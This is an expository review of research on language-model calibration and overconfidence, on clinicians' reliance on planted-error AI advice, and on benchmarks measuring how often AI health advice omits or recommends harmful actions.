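Forecasting is a clean test of calibration because no model can have seen the answers in training. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, a benchmark of 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on real events. All the questions were settled in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Five models were explicitly told to be calibrated and gave yes-or-no forecasts. All five were right 64% to 69% of the time, but their calibration errors ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2.

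The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably too high. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a probability below 50% only once. It was apparently giving its confidence in its own answer instead, and the scoring would have treated "no, 95%" as a 95% forecast of "yes". Three of the other models show the same problem to a lesser degree, while Claude Opus 4.5 does not. On a simpler comparison that avoids this problem, GPT-5.2 stated 80% confidence on average and was right 65% of the time. Among forecasts above 90%, 28% of GPT-5.2's and 21% of Claude's were wrong, whereas a calibrated forecaster would be wrong on fewer than 10%.

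Language models also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, and to give a range for each that would have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 10%. Conformal prediction, a method that adjusts ranges until they contain the truth at a chosen average rate, brought most results close to 95%, but only by making the ranges several times wider.

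The models did poorly on specialized health data. On questions from a US national health survey, their median guess was 18.0%, while the median true figure was 40.3%. They nearly always beat a flat guess of 50% for conditions that affected fewer than a fifth of people, but only 58% of the time for conditions that affected more than half. A doctor or health agency that asked for the base rate of a common condition could therefore get a figure that was much too low, with a range too narrow to show how far off it might be.

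Nel blamed GPT-5.2's poor result partly on its long reasoning, the working that some models write before they answer. This is weak evidence because of the scoring problem and the many other differences between the five models. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested the effect better by changing only the amount of reasoning within one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 300 statements from United Nations climate reports, hid the label showing how confident the scientists were in each, and asked the model to supply it. The model overstated the scientists' confidence by 6% on average without extended reasoning, and by 21.3% with up to 384 tokens of reasoning.

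A repeat of the test used substances and exposures that an international agency has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. On these, the overstatement rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. These figures measure how well the model matched the experts' confidence in a finding, not how often its answers were right. But someone deciding whether to restrict a chemical needs to know how strong the evidence is, and the model would have led them to think it stronger than the experts did.

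In the age-at-death test, however, reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent effect of reasoning on calibration. Reasoning probably helps when a model already has the information it needs to work out the answer, as with life expectancy, and does little when it lacks that information.

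Looking up the evidence seems a better remedy, but the results are mixed. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate labels rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, but the public reports print each label beside its statement, so the model may often have found the answer itself. When Hobor and colleagues tested web search on statistics that no source prints directly, the models' estimates got worse overall, most of all on health survey questions. That test used only 25 questions from each dataset.

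### Medical questions and the newest models

Some of the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy have been found with medical images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on questions about X-rays and other scans. It sampled 20 answers to each question and measured confidence by how much they agreed. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points, so the models were often repeating the same wrong answer. The gap was about 30 points in both the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3-VL, because accuracy rose from 56% to 65% while confidence rose from 86% to 95%.

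A simple statistical correction worked much better than rewording the prompt. For the mid-sized models, it cut the calibration error of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.42 to about 0.04. But it needs a set of cases with known answers, and presumably these must resemble the cases the system will be used on. It also leaves the answers in the same order of confidence, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does.

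Stronger models are overconfident too. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points on medical benchmarks, and that it was at least 90% confident in 180 of its 237 wrong answers. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, gave 346 wrong answers but was at least 90% confident in only 48 of them.

GPT-6 Sol ranked its answers by confidence at least as well as Jev did, but gave them higher confidence scores. On the most confident half or so of each model's answers, both models were right about 94% of the time. Jev therefore looks safer to anyone who trusts answers with confidence above 90% and checks the rest. A hospital that replaced Jev with GPT-6 Sol and kept its old cutoff for review could let through many more errors, even though the new model was more accurate.

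*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found something similar in October, when GPT-6 Sol judged whether texts contained made-up statements. It gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. By a rough calculation, each of the less confident decisions was about three times as likely to be wrong, so the confidence scores were somewhat informative. But a person who checked only the less confident decisions would have missed most of the errors.

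### Single-try and consistent accuracy

A benchmark score is also a kind of confidence statement, because buyers read it as a promise of how often a system will be right. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested how reliable that promise is when a model has to be right every time. They wrote 136 easy questions, most of them about images, and three close variants of each. One question was how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They compared accuracy on a single try with the chance of being right on all 16 tries, four at each version of a question.

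| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Refusals account for a few points of the shortfall in the two Claude models. The researchers also chose questions that some earlier model had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on easy questions. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on a single try.

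If errors were random, a model that was right 93.4% of the time would be right 16 times in a row only about a third of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 did so 73.7% of the time because its errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try. Asking the same question again reveals only answers that change, so it can't expose these errors.

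Models that answered one version of a question correctly could still fail another. When one of the top 12 models failed any of the four versions in a group, it usually failed just one and got the other three right every time. Checking with a second model may not help, because different models often failed the same version. For example, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle. A doctor or ecologist who tests a system on a few familiar cases before relying on it could easily miss the one it gets wrong.

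Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Interpreting medical scans and wildlife photographs also depends on this kind of perception, although the test was not about either.

### How far better models reduce the risk

One counterargument is that the problem is solving itself as newer models become more accurate and better calibrated, and some evidence supports this. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models from June and July 2026. Most of the June models were overconfident, by as much as 29 points. Among the July models, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident.

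Good calibration on one task doesn't reliably carry over to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that when models had to find answers in a body of evidence, they routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was well calibrated on portraits, stated confidence in that range for almost all of its answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on guessing writers' ages and found that stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Among the specialized models in the October test of made-up statements, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the choice of model explained 15%. A hospital or wildlife agency therefore learns more from testing a system on its own cases than from the system's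 general reputation.

Higher accuracy reduces harm if everything else stays the same, but people may respond to it by checking less. Suppose an older model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and its users catch six of the errors, so four get through. If a newer model is wrong in only four cases but its users have stopped checking, four errors still get through.

No one seems to have tested this directly with successive language models, so it remains an inference, though it fits the older finding that people are worst at catching errors in automation that has mostly been right. The nearest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who let people revise their answers after seeing a model's. Accuracy rose by about 6 to 7 points, but people's confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, roughly doubled when they saw the model's answer and nearly tripled when they also saw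 the model's stated confidence.

Checking less is partly reasonable when errors are rare. If a check catches every error, then at an error rate of 10% it is worth doing whenever the harm from an error is more than 10 times the burden of a check. At 1%, the harm must be more than 100 times that burden. Misnaming one common bat would rarely do that much harm, but an unnecessary heart procedure would. This calculation assumes that the error rate stays at 1%. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model is less accurate on its images, staff who have stopped checking will miss every additional error.

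## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

Most AI advice in medicine reaches the patient through a clinician, who can reject it, so the harm from a wrong answer depends on how often clinicians catch it. Researchers have tested this mainly by planting errors in the advice. Their results range from a sharp drop in radiologists' accuracy to almost no change in dermatologists' answers, partly because the experiments measured reliance differently.

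### Two measures of reliance

The most informative experiments use Goddard's preferred design, which compares clinicians' answers before and after they see the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which clinicians who were initially wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and a low figure means underreliance. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which clinicians who were initially right keep their answer after seeing wrong advice, and a low figure means overreliance.

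relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice / all wrong answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept after wrong advice / all right answers that met wrong advice

A perfect user would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always followed the AI's advice would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score 0% and 100%.

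*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) applied both measures to 223 dermatologists, most of them from the mailing list of the German professional association. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI rating and could move the slider. The dermatologists knew the AI was about 80% accurate. The researchers had made it wrong on five of the images and did not reveal which.

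| First answer | AI advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

The dermatologists adopted correct advice in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they needed it (10.0%). They resisted wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%).

Average accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from 64% to 65%, because the 142 answers that went from wrong to right were partly offset by 88 that went from right to wrong. The same rise could have come from 54 corrections and no new errors, or from several hundred changes in each direction.

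The dermatologists made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. They kept a wrong answer after correct advice 1,245 times, about 15 times for every time they gave up a right answer after wrong advice. If they had always copied the AI, they would have been right 79% of the time. The researchers invented this AI's ratings, so the result doesn't justify copying a real system. But an experiment that measured only automation bias would have missed most of the avoidable errors.

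The scoring probably made the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were. A rating between 41 and 60 counted as wrong for any lesion, so someone who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant one had responded to the advice but was still marked wrong. The same rule could turn a small shift into a new error, such as a move from 38 to 45 on a benign lesion. Even so, the dermatologists moved on average only about a tenth of the way toward the AI's rating.

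Doctors may underuse language models too. Sánchez reviews a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The physicians may have rejected the model's better answers, or their prompts may not have produced them.

### Experiments with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported one of the largest effects of wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

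| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study had no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging noted, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have miscategorized on their own. The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists presumably reflects both the accuracy they gained from right suggestions and the accuracy they lost from wrong ones. Choosing the exact category is also harder than deciding whether a woman needs more tests, and some of these errors might not have changed her care. Still, the experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right, which is hard to explain unless the suggestions influenced them.

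Another mammography study looked at omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Their eyes also settled on the images less often and for less time. The radiologists seem to have searched less carefully, as the attention theory of automation bias would predict, so in some cases they may never have formed an impression that conflicted with the AI's.

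A mammography system gives a short answer, while a language model also gives reasons, which could expose an error or make it more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

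Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference in the main score was 14.0 points (range 8.3 to 19.7).

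These averages probably understate the effect of each error, because half of the altered group's cases came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the whole gap came from the other three, where scores would have been about 23 points lower. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

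But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from help the comparison group received. Physicians given the flawed advice might have done no worse than they would have alone. The physicians also gave no answer before seeing the advice, so nobody can calculate either measure of reliance from the trial.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a real system makes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI model. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and often substantially wrong on the rest. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates on screen. Direct DNA sequencing requires about 25% tumor cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side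 of 25% as the true percentage. If an expert estimates too high, the laboratory may receive a sample with too little tumor DNA and miss a mutation that should guide treatment.

In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side. On average, the experts' estimates were still closer to the truth when they had the AI. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A tool can therefore improve the average estimate and still cause errors near an action threshold, where they matter most.

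The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so it is not the rate at which experts gave in to wrong advice. Küper's dermatologists switched from right to wrong in 1.5% of all cases, but in 14.4% of the cases where they had first answered correctly and then received wrong advice. The pathologists' rate in such cases must also have been higher than 7%. However, people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

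### Learning from outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors stop trusting a system once they have seen it fail. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were useless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

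They treated 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of those labeled less sensitive. Afterward, they rated the drug's effectiveness at an average of 69.5 for patients labeled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

The physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labeled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because a larger share of the first group got the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the two labels among treated patients only. If the physicians had treated both groups at the higher rate, about five more of the 30 patients labeled less sensitive would have recovered.

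In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 37% of those labeled less sensitive. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. They left about 19 of the 30 patients labeled less sensitive untreated, so they had plenty of evidence that such patients recovered just as often without the drug.

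Automation bias explains only part of this result. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway, which could account for a rating well above zero under either label. The labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

Vinas and colleagues recruited their participants online and took their word that they were doctors. They also acknowledge that it may be reasonable to defer to a system when nothing else is known about a disease, and that they never told the physicians whether anyone had validated the system. The physicians' lack of information is a good excuse for following the labels at first, but a weaker one for their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

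Feedback on the AI's mistakes didn't solve the problem either. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each. Every case included a language model's diagnosis and recommendation, which were deliberately wrong in 11 cases. After each decision, participants learned whether the advice had been right and gained or lost points.

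The clinicians accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%). Overall, they accepted 66% of the recommendations, although only 48% were right. They rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. A hospital that only surveyed its staff about trust could therefore think they are more careful than they are.

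This was a small pilot study, and most of the participants were nurses, who may rarely make such diagnoses. Participants gave no answers of their own before seeing the advice, so some who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it without the advice. Learning that one recommendation was wrong didn't show them which later ones would be wrong. At most, they could learn to be more skeptical in general, and their average trust fell only slightly over the 21 cases.

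### Whether AI advice is worse than other wrong advice

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to reading the Pakistani trial as evidence of automation bias, because wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A doctor might do just as badly after reading a mistaken note from a colleague as after reading a mistaken answer from ChatGPT. The trial did not test this, because nobody in it received the same errors from a person.

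Gaube and colleagues (2021) did make that comparison in an earlier experiment, reported in *Do as AI say*. They showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of which was wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the physicians significantly less accurate under either label. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but it still misled them, as in the experiment with nurses.

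Two earlier experiments by Vinas and colleagues also support the objection. The researchers gave members of the public the same task with wrong labels, but did not describe the labels as coming from AI. The participants made the same mistakes the physicians later made.

Rosbach and colleagues, however, cite research showing that people typically move about 30% of the way toward another person's advice, whereas their pathologists moved about halfway toward the AI's. But these figures come from different people doing different tasks. Moving halfway can also be sensible when the adviser is independent and about as accurate as the person being advised. Gaube's comparison is stronger because only the label on the advice changed.

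The objection therefore seems largely right that doctors are vulnerable to bad advice in general and that labelling it as AI advice adds little to the effect. Doctors without AI still get wrong advice from colleagues, referral letters and reference works, so a hospital should compare how often AI advice misleads doctors with how often the sources it replaces do.

Gaube and colleagues varied only the label on the advice, which human experts had written. Their experiment can't show whether a language model's long, fluent explanation is more persuasive than a colleague's brief opinion. It also doesn't account for how often doctors consult each source. A doctor who asked a colleague about one difficult case a day and a language model about ten would get more wrong advice from the model, even if it were somewhat more accurate.

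### Experience, training and time pressure

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to read a mammogram correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, which could lead to unnecessary tests for a healthy woman.

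*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an even starker contrast. In the study, 21 clinicians judged real case records, some with software that highlighted signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 66.7%. These figures are uncertain because the reported percentages imply that the clinicians made only about ten decisions with wrong advice. Fully trained clinicians were also right less often when the software was right (56.3%) than when it was wrong, which is probably due to chance.

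Experience seems to protect people from wrong advice largely by making them rely less on all advice, including good advice. In Küper's study, the more experienced dermatologists were slightly better at resisting wrong advice and slightly worse at adopting right advice. These effects roughly canceled out, and accuracy rose by 0.7 points among dermatologists with up to five years of experience and 1.1 points among the rest, a difference that was not significant. In Rosbach's study, more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI.

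Dermatologists who trusted the AI system more followed more of its advice, both right and wrong. Persuading clinicians to trust AI more, or less, would therefore mostly trade one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, clinicians would need to be able to tell which advice was wrong.

Less experienced people may still gain more from a good system, since they have more to learn from it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 40 radiographers and 54 students with an AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. The AI's feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the feedback was wrong. It also didn't help students on images that showed an injury or disease, where errors matter most.

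There is less evidence on training. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken the 20-hour course on AI and were still misled, so that much training is not enough. But the course may have prevented some errors, which the trial could not measure because it had no untrained group. The same team has since run a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, to see whether a prompt during the task works better.

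Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by giving the pathologists a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI turned a right answer wrong in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. But when this happened, the pathologists' estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. They also moved slightly further toward the AI's estimate when hurried, 54% of the way compared with 48%.

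With so few cases, the difference in severity could be chance, and the equal counts don't show that time pressure is harmless. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from a backlog of cases. Outside medicine, some earlier studies found that hurried people rely more on automation, and others found that they rely less. The AI made the pathologists more accurate on average in both conditions, and the gain was larger under the countdown, so hurried clinicians may benefit more from advice even though they have less time to check it.

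Clinicians' own confidence is a poor guide to whether the AI's advice is right. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 when they had the AI, and they relied on it more when they felt more confident. In the autism study, confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong. Clinicians who check the AI's advice only when they feel unsure will therefore miss many of its errors.

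### From planted errors to practice

Most of these experiments included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. The advice was wrong for 21% of the skin lesions, 30% of the mammograms after the training set, half of the cases in the altered group of the Pakistani trial, and 52% of the nurses' cases. Researchers plant this many because they need enough errors to study. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how people respond to an error, but a poor guide to how much harm a system does overall.

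Küper's figures show how much the error rate matters. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by about 3 points on images with right advice and fell by about 7 points on images with wrong advice. If e is the share of advice that is wrong, then

change in accuracy = (1 − e) × gain with right advice − e × loss with wrong advice

When 21% of the advice is wrong, this gives the one-point gain that Küper observed. If the dermatologists had responded the same way to an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would have gained about 2.6 points. At an error rate of about 31%, they would have gained nothing.

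However, clinicians might check a more reliable AI less carefully, so each of its errors could do more damage than each error in the experiment. Küper also chose the misclassified images at random, whereas a real system probably makes more of its mistakes on difficult images. Clinicians are more likely to misclassify those images without AI, so wrong advice would change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but clinicians would also be less able to recognize the AI's error.

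Experiments that use written cases or isolated images leave out much of what helps doctors catch mistakes. In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient again, look at earlier scans, order another test or ask a colleague, and a wrong diagnosis may become obvious when the treatment fails. But participants in an experiment know they are being studied and have no other patients waiting. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more.

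The research is also patchy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 10 of 57 studies described overreliance or related biases, while others described clinicians dismissing alerts or distrusting the AI. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

Results from actual breast screening are more encouraging. In the large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, with almost 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had 44% fewer readings to do. In an interim analysis, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. These figures include the effects of any wrong advice the radiologists followed, so the AI's benefits outweighed its errors in this program.

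The trial does not show how often the AI misled radiologists. Screening with AI still missed about one cancer in five, and radiologists might have noticed some of those without it. To find out, researchers would have to record what radiologists thought before seeing the AI's assessment, which would add back some of the work the AI saves.

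## How often AI health advice is harmful, and documented cases

Experiments with planted errors cannot show how often real systems give bad advice. To measure that, researchers first have to decide what counts as harm, which is hard because answers can leave out something important. A doctor who knows a drug is dangerous can spot the mistake when a chatbot recommends it, but nothing looks wrong in an answer that makes six sensible suggestions and omits an urgent blood test.

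### The NOHARM benchmark

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test that counts both kinds of error. They chose 100 questions, ten from each of ten specialties, that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients. They changed incidental details to protect the patients' identities. Eight language models then proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Merging duplicates left 4,249 possible actions.

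Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). Ratings near the middle indicate milder harm or uncertain benefit. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it as severe. An AI grader compares each system's answer with the list of rated actions. In a check, it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

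In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wanted to continue treatment. Her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with protective drugs, a slower infusion and close monitoring. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, but its long list of precautions could easily reassure a doctor who isn't a specialist.

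In July 2026 the team released a revision covering 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The table shows the share of cases in which a system made at least one severe error.

| Measure | Earlier version | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Best system | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Worst system | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Recommending nothing at all | 29% | 37% |
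| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 77% | more than 80% |

AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies the system with the 2.9% rate as LiSA, the company's own clinical tool. Wu and colleagues found that the clinical tools generally did better than the general models. In the earlier version, the five models with the fewest severe errors, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each made 12 to 15 across the 100 cases, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini each made about 40. Recommending nothing scored worse in the revision, so the scoring probably became stricter, and the improvement among the best systems is likely to be real.

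These rates apply to someone who treats the answer as a complete plan. They don't measure the share of patients whom the advice would injure, because the grader often counts an action as omitted if an answer implies it without stating it, and a doctor might order a routine test without being told to.

The study's design also partly explains the large share of omissions. In the earlier version, omissions made up 64% of severe errors for a program that picked actions at random, compared with 77% for the models. The grader scores only actions on the list, so it would not count a dangerous suggestion that nobody had listed. Omission is probably still the larger problem, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figure.

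*IatroBench* (2026) found the same pattern in a separate test of six models, all of which scored higher for harm from omission than for harm from commission. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, 0.79, but it also did the main scoring, so its lead is less certain than the overall pattern.

### Comparing the models with doctors

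Recommending nothing carried a risk of severe harm in more cases than any system's advice did. Wu and colleagues use this to argue that withholding AI help carries risks too. But a doctor without AI would rarely do nothing. The comparison also depends on how errors are counted. In the earlier version, doing nothing produced 29 severe errors and the worst models made 40, though the models' errors were concentrated in fewer cases.

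Real doctors are a better comparison. In the earlier version, ten internists answered 30 of the cases using ordinary references but no AI. On a safety score that weighted errors by severity, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the internists, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower.

For the revision, 101 practicing physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They used conventional references for two, could consult GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for two. The researchers graded the plans with a measure called severity-weighted F1, which combines recall, the share of the right actions that a plan includes, with precision, the share of its recommended actions that are right:

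F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has one right item at each level, and a plan includes the mild and severe ones plus one mildly harmful item. Its recall is 25/33, its precision is 25/26, and its F1 is 85%. If the plan had left out the severe item instead of the moderate one, its F1 would have been 42%.

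Physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 scored significantly higher than they did with conventional references. They would have scored higher still, and beaten GPT-5.4 itself, if they had adopted everything it suggested. The dermatologists showed the same underreliance. Many physicians barely used the assistant, sending an average of 1.8 messages in the cases where they consulted it. Because the comparison uses F1, it doesn't show how often the doctors' own plans risked severe harm, so their rate can't be compared with the 2.9% and the 24.6%.

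### Members of the public using chatbots

Patients are less able than doctors to fill in what an answer omits. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. But a count of unsafe answers doesn't measure problems with how patients ask their questions or what they do after reading the answers.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Their randomized trial included 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant imagined being the patient in a scenario, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. They chose among five courses of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.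 Three groups each had to consult a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search and their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time, but participants using the same models did so less than 35% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models. Each of the four groups chose the right course of action in roughly 43% of cases and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

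In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Part of the drop came from what users left out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message lacked important details, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

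An even larger loss came afterward, as 69% of conversations contained a relevant condition but less than 35% of participants' final answers did. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The conversations apparently did little to help them judge which suggestions were right.

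The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but scores on medical exam questions would not show whether they do. The 2024 models' scores barely predicted how well people did with them, and conversations with simulated patients went better than those with real people.

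### Advice on urgency

Even with the full scenario, the models in the Oxford trial were much better at naming a condition than at recommending the right course of action, which they did only 56% of the time. The same weakness appeared in a test of ChatGPT Health, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, access to care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the advice. The tool had to choose between staying home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once. It rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and recommended a doctor in 65% of cases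 where the patient could safely have stayed home.

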